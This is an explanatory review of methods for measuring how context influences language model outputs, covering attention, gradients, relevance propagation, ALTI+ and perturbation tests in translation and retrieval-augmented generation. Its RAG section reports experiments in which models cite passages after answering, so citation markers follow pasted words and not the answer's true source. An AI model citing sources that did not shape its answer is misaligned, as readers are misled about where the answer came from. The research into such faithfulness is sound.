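# Measuring how much context influences machine translation and retrieval-augmented generation, and extending the methods to reasoning chains

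## What it means for context to influence a generated text

Context attribution estimates how much each part of a language model's input influenced the text that the model generated. When a model translates a sentence or answers a question from a set of documents, its input includes the sentence or question, any earlier sentences or documents provided, and the words it has already written. The model can also draw on facts memorised in its weights, the numerical parameters adjusted during training. Readers can't tell from the text alone which of these sources influenced it. Attribution methods therefore give each part of the input an attribution score, a number that estimates its influence on a given output.

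Machine translation is convenient for developing such methods. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) chose it because a translation has fewer acceptable wordings than open-ended writing, which makes automatic checks easier, and because annotated translation data already existed. The same problem of measuring context's influence arises in systems that answer from retrieved documents and cite them.

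### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The system then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

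In translation with context, three things condition each step: the source *x* (the text to translate), the target prefix *y*<sub><*i*</sub> (the output so far) and the context *C* (for instance the preceding sentences). Sarti and colleagues' notation for the probability of the next token is

$$P(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i},\, C)$$

and leaving out *C* gives the probability of the same token without context. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since that product gets tiny very quickly, researchers usually add up logarithms instead. They can also feed the model a fixed text and read off the probability of each token, a procedure that goes by the name of forced decoding. It makes a simple comparison possible: how probable would this exact answer have been with one document missing?

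The target prefix complicates the idea of influence because context can affect a token indirectly, through the tokens before it. Suppose a retrieved document leads a model to write "Heath" in answer to a question about a film. The next token, "Ledger", follows almost automatically from "Heath" with or without the document, so the document influences "Ledger" only by leading the model to write "Heath" first.

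How cleanly these inputs separate depends on the model's architecture. In an encoder-decoder translation model, the encoder turns the source into a set of vectors before the decoder generates any text. The decoder then generates the translation from those vectors and the target prefix, which reach it through separate channels. A decoder-only model, such as Llama or Mistral, has no separate encoder. The same layers process the documents, the question and the answer so far as one long sequence, so an analyst who wants to compare "the source" with "the prefix" has to separate them by their position in that sequence.

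Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches an external collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The aim is to reduce invented answers and to let readers check the answers they get, often through citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses Wikipedia, divided into chunks of 100 tokens, as its collection. A keyword search returns 30 chunks, a second model re-ranks them, and the top five go into the prompt. However, the model can still ignore the passages and answer from what it memorised in training.

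### Support, influence and share

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of Germany?", which any language model can answer. The prompt contains a passage stating that the capital is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the passage. The citation is correct, but the model would very probably have given the same answer without the passage.

In an invented example, a model might give "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with the passage and 0.98 without it. The passage fully supports the answer, but including it barely changes the probability.

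Support is a relation between two texts, so a person or an entailment classifier (a separate model trained to judge whether one text implies another) can check it without running the model that generated the answer. Influence depends on how that model used its input, which can't be determined by reading the passage. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object to entailment-based citation because a passage can imply the answer even when the model relied on memory. Support and influence are both usually called "attribution". To distinguish them, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, proposed "corroborative" for sources that support a statement and "contributive" for sources that caused it. Their contributive sources were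 training data, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, extended the term to passages in the prompt. They also describe the reverse case, in which a model misreads a passage and writes something false, so the passage caused the statement even though nothing in the prompt supports it.

Influence can also be expressed as a share, the proportion of the total influence on an output that came from the passage, the question or the target prefix. That total depends on the method. If two passages both name Berlin, removing either may change nothing while removing both changes a lot, so the separate effects don't add up to the joint one. Some methods avoid this by dividing a fixed amount among the input tokens. But the model's memory is not an input token, so a method that always distributes 100 percent over the prompt and prefix will attribute all of "Berlin" to them, even where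 the fact came from the model's weights.

The Berlin case also shows that "influence" is ambiguous. Removing the passage shows whether the answer depended on it, but not whether the model copied the word from the passage when it was there. The model may have copied the word even if it could have produced the same one from memory. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal impact on it, and they admit that this definition is abstract and needs concrete tests.

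Their own experiment tested for what they call post-rationalisation, in which the model answers first and then cites whatever document matches. They took short statements from the answers of Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, inserted them into other documents and ran the model again. Among re-runs in which the old statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when it was a random document, and in 57 percent when it was a relevant document that the first answer had not cited.

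Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and added a control run without the pasted words. Citations moved to the doctored passage for 14.8 percent of claims on one Wikipedia-based dataset and 2.9 percent on a dataset of web text, with two other datasets in between. The control can't explain why these figures are so much lower than 57 percent, because the control rate is zero by construction for relevant but uncited passages. The difference might instead come from the model, the prompt or the scoring (Khan and Bhuyan counted all re-runs), which all differed between the experiments. Neither experiment shows that the answers came from memory, but both show that pasted words can move a citation marker, which makes the marker poor evidence of where an answer came from.

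### Four families of attribution methods

If the citation isn't enough to show that the context influenced the text, one has to examine the model's computation. Most methods for this belong to one of four families. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) briefly describes what they calculate and how much computation they need.

A model computes attention weights whenever it runs, so reading them takes a single forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). To update one position in the text, an attention layer compares that position with the others it has access to, converts the comparisons into weights λ<sub>*i*</sub> that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum Σλ<sub>*i*</sub>**v**<sub>*i*</sub>, where **v**<sub>*i*</sub> is a vector carrying the content of position *i*.

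Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output score is to small changes in an input token's vector. Multiplying the gradient by that vector estimates how much the token contributed to the score. This requires one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients, a variant that averages the gradient over many points between a blank input and the real one, requires several dozen of each.

Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs until it reaches the tokens. This too takes one forward and one backward pass. The difficulty is in implementing it, because every type of layer needs its own rule for dividing the score.

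Ablation removes or masks a part of the input and measures the change in output probability. It is the easiest method to interpret but also the slowest, because *n* parts require *n* + 1 forward passes. A prompt of 300 sentences, for example, needs 301. Forced decoding keeps the number of passes from growing with the number of tokens in the answer. Surrogate models reduce the number further by using a small sample of removals to predict the effect of others.

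### The dispute over attention

Attention takes the least computation of the four methods. It is also appealing because it gives one weight per word, which can be displayed directly as a heat-map. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether these heat-maps explain anything.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained classifiers on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They ranked the words of each review by attention weight and compared this ranking with rankings based on gradients and on leaving out each word in turn. On one large set of reviews, the average agreement was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They then searched for alternative weights that would give the same prediction. In one scathing review, the word weighted most heavily was "waste" under the original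 weights and "was" under the alternative ones, but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered the weights of trained classifiers but reached a milder conclusion, that attention predicts importance noisily and is not a fail-safe indicator.

One reason to expect this is that the vector at each position usually already contains information from neighbouring words when an attention layer weighs it, so a high weight on "was" may reflect the whole phrase around it. Jain and Wallace's results are consistent with this explanation: when they replaced the recurrent network, which mixes words together, with a simple one that doesn't, the agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65. The weight also leaves out **v**<sub>*i*</sub>, the vector it multiplies, so a large weight contributes very little when that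 vector is negligible.

According to Bastings and Filippova's summary, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that such findings don't rule attention out as an explanation in general, and offered tests for when it can serve as one. Another objection was that text classifiers may be the wrong models to test, because random attention weights barely hurt them, whereas uniform weights badly damage a translation model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that the early studies mostly used encoder models for classification.

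More recent work suggests that attention weights contain information about context's influence, but that it has to be extracted. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the weights of attention heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) as features and learns which combination of them predicts the effect of ablations. The resulting scores match those of methods that need much more computation. This supports using attention to measure influence, though the method relies on ablations to learn which heads are informative.

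### Plausible scores and faithful scores

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that an explanation's plausibility should be kept separate from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice means how well the attribution scores agree with what human annotators consider relevant. Faithfulness is how well the scores agree with what actually influenced the model. For example, a heat-map that highlights "waste" in a bad review is plausible whether or not that word influenced the model.

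With the Berlin prompt, a method can agree with human annotators without being right about the model, and vice versa. Suppose the model answered from memory and removing the passage changes nothing. A method that gives its top score to "The capital of Germany is Berlin" will match any human annotator but be wrong about what influenced the model. Now suppose the prompt also contains a sentence about Berlin's nightlife, and the repetition of "Berlin" there made the model more likely to generate the word. A method that highlights the nightlife sentence will be correct, even though its choice looks foolish to a reader.

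An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not use human judgement to measure faithfulness, and that they should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any short summary of a large computation will be wrong for some inputs.

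Plausibility is fairly simple to measure because explanations can be compared with human annotations. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven datasets in which annotators had marked the evidence for each answer, and scored explanations by their overlap with the marked words. Faithfulness has no equivalent annotations to score against.

### The perturbation test

The usual way round this is to treat the scores as a prediction. If the highest-scored parts of the input really influenced the output, removing them should make the output much less probable. DeYoung and colleagues call the measure comprehensiveness:

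$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Here *m*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability that the model gives its original answer *j* on the full input, and *x* \ *r* is the input without the highlighted parts *r*. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35, the score is 0.55. For generated text, the same test uses forced decoding to measure the drop in the log-probability of the original response. The companion measure, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted parts and checks whether the model still gives its original answer.

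The test has known weaknesses. A text with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the input is strange and not because something important is missing. The score can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that, on one dataset, combining existing explainers with a procedure designed to game the measure raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention scores and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random scores, without changing the classifier's accuracy.

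A subtler fault affects versions of the test that delete words at random in proportion to their scores. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that when the test retains the important words, a method with higher average scores keeps more words, which gives it an unfair advantage. They rescale every method's scores so that the expected number of retained words is the same for all methods.

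In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) built test cases where the right attribution is known in advance. One of their passages places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" can only have got it from the passage. Across five models and four datasets, raw attention and integrated gradients did poorly in most settings. The best method took its scores from attention heads chosen for their role in context use. Every method became less accurate as the context grew longer, and with two passages each was biased towards either the earlier or the later one. The design relies on the passage contradicting what the model memorised, so it cannot establish the right attribution when the two agree, as they do about Berlin.

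## Source sentence against target prefix in translation, by relevance propagation

Translation models sometimes produce fluent sentences that have little to do with the source. Researchers usually attribute these hallucinated translations to excessive influence from the target prefix: the model continues its own sentence instead of translating. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) tests this explanation by measuring what proportion of each prediction comes from the source and what proportion from the prefix.

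In an earlier attempt, Xutai Ma and colleagues (2018) trained a second decoder without access to the source and compared its predictions with those of the normal decoder. Voita and colleagues objected that this comparison doesn't measure whether the normal decoder used the source, since it may have done so even for words the second decoder can guess without it.

They instead used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to find which pixels contributed to an image classifier's output. Voita and other colleagues had already applied LRP to a translation model in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), but only to rank attention heads, so they stopped the propagation partway through the encoder. The 2020 work continued the propagation to the individual words.

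### Dividing one neuron's relevance

LRP starts from the logit of the token that the model ranks highest and passes that amount back through the network. Each neuron (one number in a layer's vectors) gets a relevance *R*, and the total has to stay the same from layer to layer. This is the conservation principle:

$$\sum_k R_k^{(l)} = f(x) \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the logit, and the sum runs over all the neurons *k* in a layer. The principle fixes the total but leaves open how a neuron should divide its relevance among its inputs, and several rules exist for that. Voita and colleagues chose the αβ-rule. If input *i* has the value *x<sub>i</sub>* and its connection to neuron *j* has the weight *w<sub>ij</sub>*, it contributes *z<sub>ij</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>*, and the relevance it receives from *j* is

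$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( \alpha \, \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} + \beta \, \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}} \right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative contributions, and *z<sub>j</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *z<sub>j</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are their respective sums, including the neuron's bias (a constant it adds to its inputs). Voita and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0, which discards the negative contributions.

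For example, a neuron with no bias might have three inputs that contribute +3, +1 and −2. The positive contributions add up to 4, so the inputs' shares of the neuron's relevance are 3/4 = 0.75, 1/4 = 0.25 and 0. If the neuron has a relevance of 0.2, its inputs receive 0.15, 0.05 and 0. An input's total relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds into. The procedure then repeats one layer down.

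Other rules divide the same neuron's relevance differently. With α = β = ½, the shares are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, so the input with the negative contribution gets the largest share. The more common ε-rule divides each contribution by the sum of all three, which is 2 here, and gives 1.5, 0.5 and −1. All three sets of shares add up to 1, but a share of 1.5 is hard to interpret as a proportion, and Voita and colleagues needed shares that were never negative.

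### From one neuron to the whole model

The αβ-rule works wherever a neuron adds up weighted inputs. Three operations in a translation model need extra treatment: the softmax inside attention layers, layer normalisation (which rescales each vector to a standard spread) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). For these, Voita and colleagues used a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a function with a straight-line approximation. It gives each of the *n* inputs the contribution

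$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f(\hat{x}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$$

where *f* now stands for the operation in question and *x̂* is a reference point, for which they took the zero vector. The second term is then just the gradient multiplied by the input. The first term takes whatever the function outputs when all its inputs are zero and divides it equally. A residual connection outputs zero in that case and has a gradient of 1, so each of the two numbers being added contributes its own value. A softmax over four attention scores outputs 0.25 even when all four are zero, so each score starts with 0.0625 before the gradient term. These contributions then go into the αβ-rule like any others.

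An encoder-decoder model isn't a single stack of layers, so the propagation happens in two steps. The relevance first travels back through the decoder. Every decoder layer takes in the encoder's final vectors as well as the vectors of the prefix, so at every layer some relevance "leaks" to the encoder. The leaked relevance then travels back through the encoder to the source tokens, and what stayed in the decoder ends up on the prefix tokens. Adding up the neurons of each token, and treating the logit as 1, gives

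$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

at every generation step *t*. The first token has no prefix, so its source share is always 1.

### How the balance shifts within a sentence

Voita and colleagues trained Transformer base, a standard translation architecture of the time with six encoder and six decoder layers, on random subsets of 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs from the WMT14 English–French corpus. They averaged the shares over 1,000 evaluation pairs with fixed lengths in each language (20 English tokens and 23 French tokens, for example), so that each generation step was comparable across sentences. Most of the results come from the model trained on 1 million pairs.

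The source share fell as the translation went on and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues think a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words come next but makes fluency harder to maintain.

The source share may fall simply because the prefix gets longer. If every token had equal influence, the source share in a 20-token sentence would fall from 20/21 (95 percent) at the second step to 20/42 (48 percent) at the twenty-third. But a longer prefix doesn't always produce this decline. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sánchez-Cartagena, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2021) found that the source share declined in translation from English but stayed nearly flat in translation into English. They suggest that the decoder relies less on earlier words when producing English because English lacks gender and case agreement.

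Voita and colleagues also measured entropy, which is low when a few tokens have most of the influence and high when many tokens share it. The entropy of the source contributions rose until about two thirds of the translation was complete and then fell, except at the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token, where it was very high. The model apparently uses information from the whole source to determine when the translation should end.

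### Random prefixes and exposure bias

Voita and colleagues next varied the prefix, using forced decoding with reference translations, the model's own translations and random French sentences from the same evaluation set. The source share was higher and more concentrated with the model's own translations than with the references, perhaps because models write simpler sentences than human translators do. With random prefixes the source share dropped a lot at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long.

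Voita and colleagues interpret this drop as the model starting to hallucinate. But a low source share is not itself a hallucinated translation, and once the prefix is about something else, continuing it may be the only way to write grammatical French. A translation system in normal use also does not start from an unrelated sentence. The experiment shows that the source share can fall this far, but other work, including studies with the later method ALTI+ from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), examined hallucinations that arise naturally.

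The experiments with random prefixes also tested a theory about what causes hallucinations. During standard training, a model predicts each token after a correct prefix from a human translation. In use, it continues its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Chaojun Wang and Rico Sennrich argued in 2020 that exposure bias makes models rely too much on the prefix, but they did not measure that reliance.

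Voita and colleagues compared the standard model with two alternatives that should suffer less from the problem. Minimum risk training scores whole translations that the model itself produces. For each source sentence they sampled 50 translations, added the reference, and adjusted the model to minimise the expected error

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x, \theta)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

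where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *ỹ* is a sampled translation, *y* is the reference and Δ is the negative of a sentence-level BLEU score (a measure of word overlap with the reference). The other alternative, word dropout, is much cruder: it replaces 10 percent of the tokens with random ones during training. They tried it on the target side and, for comparison, on the source side.

With random prefixes, the model with minimum risk training had the highest source share and the most concentrated source contributions. Target-side dropout also raised the source share, and source-side dropout lowered it. With the model's own prefixes, minimum risk training and target-side dropout again raised the share, but source-side dropout made no noticeable difference.

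This fits the theory, though the dropout result is weak support for it. Corrupting either side of the training data makes that side less useful for prediction, so its influence should fall whether or not exposure bias causes hallucinations. The result for minimum risk training is stronger support, but that method also changes what the model is rewarded for, so exposure bias isn't the only difference.

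### More data, and the stages of training

In models trained on more sentence pairs, the source sentence had more influence (a higher source share), and that influence was concentrated in fewer source words (lower source entropy).

Voita and colleagues also followed the model trained on 1 million pairs through its training. After about 20,000 batches, out of roughly 57,000, the distribution of influence over tokens was already close to its final state. The route there was not a straight one:

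| Stage | Source share | Source entropy | Target entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: most of the change | falls | falls | falls |
| 2: substantial change | rises | rises | rises |
| 3: slow convergence | falls | rises | falls |

With 20 million pairs, Voita and colleagues saw a fourth, much slower stage in which both entropies fell again. Early positions in the sentence changed the most. The relative lengths of the stages resembled those that Jonathan Frankle and colleagues had found in a small image classifier by tracking gradients and weights. Voita and colleagues leave this curious similarity between two very different networks for future work.

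### Are the shares right?

All of these findings depend on the shares being correct. The shares add up to 1 because LRP is designed to conserve relevance, so their sum is no evidence that they are correct. In the neuron example above, three rules all conserve relevance, but an input gets half of the influence or none depending on the rule.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the implementation by Voita and colleagues does not conserve relevance within the attention layers and restores the total afterwards by normalising. They left it out of their comparison for that reason, and because other researchers had found it numerically unstable.

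The choice of α and β is another weak point. Voita and colleagues say in a footnote that they looked at heat-maps in preliminary experiments and found that α = β = ½ did not give "reasonable contribution patterns". They were judging the method by whether its results looked plausible, when its purpose was to find out what influenced the model. They may well have chosen correctly, since giving half of a neuron's relevance to inputs that opposed it seems odd, but they didn't test the choice with an ablation. With β = 0, a source word that influences the output by making a wrong translation less likely gets no relevance for doing so.

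The rule they settled on also has a known fault. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied α = 1, β = 0 in image classifiers. Without negative values, passing relevance through a layer amounts to multiplying it by a matrix of non-negative shares. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into the same pattern at a different scale. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the heat-maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical, so the heat-map hardly depended on the class it was supposed to explain.

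This would need checking in translation models, since they have attention layers and the classifiers did not. A simple check would be to explain an unlikely token instead of the top one and see whether the shares change. The differences that Voita and colleagues found between prefixes and between training methods don't settle the question, because changing the prefix or the training method also changes the activations in every layer. An insensitive rule may still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes rules that filter out negative relevance as reliable when tested by covering up parts of the input, even though their results barely change when the network's parameters are randomised.

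### Later use in translation

Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues used the method to check whether a training trick worked as intended. They trained models on small corpora to translate between English and German, Hebrew or Vietnamese, and added artificial tasks such as producing the translation in reverse order. These tasks make the prefix less informative, which should force the model to use the source. The source share rose in all six translation directions, by about as much as Voita and colleagues had obtained from more data, and translation quality rose by around 1.6 BLEU points on average. Because the method needs sentences of equal length, they could measure the shares on only 28 to 48 sentences per language pair.

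They also counted likely hallucinations in real translations between English and German. The texts were IT, legal and medical, unlike the training data, and their method produced fewer hallucinations than the baseline. This is better evidence of a link between source influence and hallucination than the results with random prefixes. But they measured the shares only on reference translations of ordinary sentences, so the source share in the hallucinated translations is unknown.

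Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, applied the method to models that learn partly or wholly without human translations. These models use back-translation, in which single-language text is translated back and forth. They again found distinct training stages, but the effect of the data was less consistent. For French and Kazakh, back-translation gave a higher source share than human translations did, while for Gujarati it gave a lower one. Models trained on less data had high source shares, contrary to the earlier result. The Gujarati models also scored below 3 BLEU, which means they could hardly translate. A high source share alone therefore doesn't reliably show that a model translates well.

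### Relevance propagation in large language models

Researchers working on newer models have mostly tried to fix the rules for attention. The model computes both the attention weights and the value vectors from the input, so a rule has to divide relevance between them. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that existing explanation methods can badly violate conservation in transformers, and proposed treating parts of the computation as constants. If the attention weights are held constant, all the relevance goes to the values. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, and passes the weights' half back through the softmax.

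When relevance is split equally between the factors of a product, the attribution depends on where the brackets are, even though the function is the same. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). Both divisions conserve the total. Setting any one of the numbers to zero changes the result by 24 in either case.

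You et al. then compared both attention rules with the effect of masking one word at a time in BERT, an encoder model from 2018. Arras et al. tested the rules on verb agreement. Because a verb's form depends on its subject, they checked how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Test | Model | Weights held constant | Relevance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with masking, short film reviews (You and colleagues) | BERT-base | 0.52 | 0.22 |
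| Correlation with masking, longer film reviews (You and colleagues) | BERT-base | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Subject in top two tokens (Arras and colleagues) | BERT-base | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Subject in top two tokens (Arras and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Subject in top two tokens (Arras and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Neither rule is better overall. On BERT, the equal split was better at finding the grammatical subject and worse at predicting the effect of masking, although the two studies used different tasks. Arras and colleagues say they can't explain why the ranking changes between model families. Anyone applying LRP to a new model therefore has to test the rule on that model first.

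Until recently, the rules also ignored word order. Transformers encode each token's position separately from its meaning, and *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) shows that earlier versions of the rules lose the relevance that belongs to positions. The paper's correction assigns each position's relevance to the token at that position. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, the correction raised the score on a perturbation test slightly, from 0.365 to 0.377. Surprisingly, positional relevance alone scored 0.374, higher than the uncorrected method.

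*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the need to write new code for each new architecture. Its method propagates relevance through the graph of elementary operations that software libraries already record for computing gradients, so it doesn't depend on a particular model design.

Applications of LRP in 2026 have moved away from the balance between source and prefix. *CRANE* (2026) uses LRP to find neurons in multilingual models that matter for a particular language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses token scores from AttnLRP to reduce a multimodal model's hallucinations while it is running.

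## ALTI+ and the detection of hallucinated translations

Voita and colleagues saw low source shares only when they forced the model to continue random prefixes. Natural hallucinations are rare, so testing the idea on them requires measuring the source share of thousands of translations, but relevance propagation is slow. Javier Ferrando and colleagues developed a faster method, ALTI+, in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. It needs no backward pass because it uses numbers that the model already computes while translating.

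ALTI+ extends ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which members of the same group designed for encoder models. ALTI builds on attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema published in 2020. Rollout treats the model as a network in which every token at every layer is a node, and the attention weight between two nodes is the strength of their link. The strength of a path is the product of its links. A token's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all the paths connecting them, which can be computed by multiplying the layers' attention matrices. ALTI keeps the paths but measures the links differently, because attention weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply.

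### Scoring the tokens within a layer

When an attention block updates position *i*, it adds up weighted vectors from all positions *j*. It then adds a bias and the position's own previous vector (the residual connection), and normalises the result:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j F_i(x_j) + b_O + x_i\Big), \qquad F_i(x_j) = \sum_h W_O^h\, \alpha_{i,j}^h\, W_V^h\, x_j$$

Here *α* is the attention weight in head *h*, *W<sub>V</sub>* and *W<sub>O</sub>* are learned matrices, *b<sub>O</sub>* is the bias and LN is layer normalisation. Normalising includes dividing by the standard deviation of the summed vector, which would normally prevent anyone from splitting the result into separate terms. But once the model has processed the sentence, that standard deviation is just a known number. The normalisation can then apply to each term separately:

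$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \epsilon$$

The vector *T<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the part of the output that comes from token *j*, and *ε* contains the bias terms. The previous vector *x<sub>i</sub>* is included in token *i*'s own part, *T<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*). The decomposition is exact so far.

The next step is a choice. ALTI measures how close each part is to the whole, using the Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' entries):

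$$d_{i,j} = \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1, \qquad c_{i,j} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert\tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 - d_{i,j})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert\tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 - d_{i,k})}$$

A token that supplied a vector of zeros would be exactly ‖*x̃<sub>i</sub>*‖<sub>1</sub> away from the output and get a contribution of 0.

Suppose the output is (3, 1), which has size 4, and three tokens supplied the parts (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Their distances from the output are 1, 2 and 5. Subtracting these from 4 gives 3, 2 and −1, and the formula replaces the −1 with 0. The contributions are therefore 0.6, 0.4 and 0. As in the version of relevance propagation that Voita and colleagues used, a token that works against the output gets no share.

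### Combining the layers

A decoder layer has two attention blocks. The first, self-attention, combines the vectors of the prefix tokens. The second, cross-attention, combines the encoder's vectors and adds them to the first block's output, which arrives as a single vector through the residual connection. ALTI+ scores this residual vector alongside the encoder's vectors, then divides its contribution among the prefix tokens according to their scores in the first block. In each layer, the contributions from the source and the prefix add up to 1.

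The source share then builds up from layer to layer:

$$R^{\,l}_{\text{source}} = C^{\,l}_{\text{prefix}} \cdot R^{\,l-1}_{\text{source}} + C^{\,l}_{\text{source}}$$

The first term is source information that entered at a lower layer and reached layer *l* through the prefix positions. The second term is what layer *l* takes directly from the source. It already includes multiplication by the encoder's contributions, which traces the encoder's vectors back to individual source words.

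If a decoder has two layers and one prefix token, and each layer takes 0.5 from the source and 0.5 from the prefix, the source share after the first layer is 0.5. The second layer takes 0.5 directly from the source and 0.5 from the prefix, but half of that prefix input came from the source in the first layer. The total source share is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the prefix keeps 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

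A third layer of the same kind would raise the source share to 0.875, even though every layer still divides its input equally. Source shares from models of different depths are therefore not directly comparable, and a threshold chosen for one model may be useless for another.

ALTI+ decomposes only the attention blocks, leaving out the feed-forward layer in each decoder layer and its normalisation. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so they don't move information between tokens. However, they can amplify one part of a vector and suppress another, while ALTI+ treats the proportions as unchanged.

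Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI+ also stops at the decoder's final vector, before the softmax. Every candidate for the next word therefore gets the same source share, so the method can't explain why the model gave one word a higher probability than another. Relevance propagation at least starts from the logit of a particular word.

### Word alignment and the end-of-sentence token

To test the contributions, Ferrando and colleagues compared them with human word alignments, which match each translated word to its source word. They trained a six-layer German–English model five times and used 508 annotated sentence pairs. The alignment error rate, where lower is better, was 38.8 percent for ALTI+ and 47.7 percent for attention weights. Two earlier methods based on vector lengths scored 41.4 and 42.5 percent.

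This test measures plausibility, and the paper warns that an explanation can match human alignments without being faithful. The test also covers only the cross-attention contributions in the fifth layer, where such models tend to align words. A method could do well on it and still get the total source share wrong.

Much of the improvement seems to come from how ALTI+ treats the token that marks the end of the source sentence. Attention weights are often very high on this token, but its value vector is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the output, and ALTI+ gives it almost no contribution. In nearly every layer, the more attention the token got, the larger the residual connection's contribution was. Since attention weights must add up to 1, putting weight on a vector close to zero lets the model ignore the source when the prefix is enough, for instance when it only has to finish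 a word.

### Source shares across languages and during training

Ferrando and colleagues next applied ALTI+ to M2M, a model that translates between any two of 100 languages. The model's source share was much lower when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. There was no similar drop when the model translated from Zulu or Xhosa into English.

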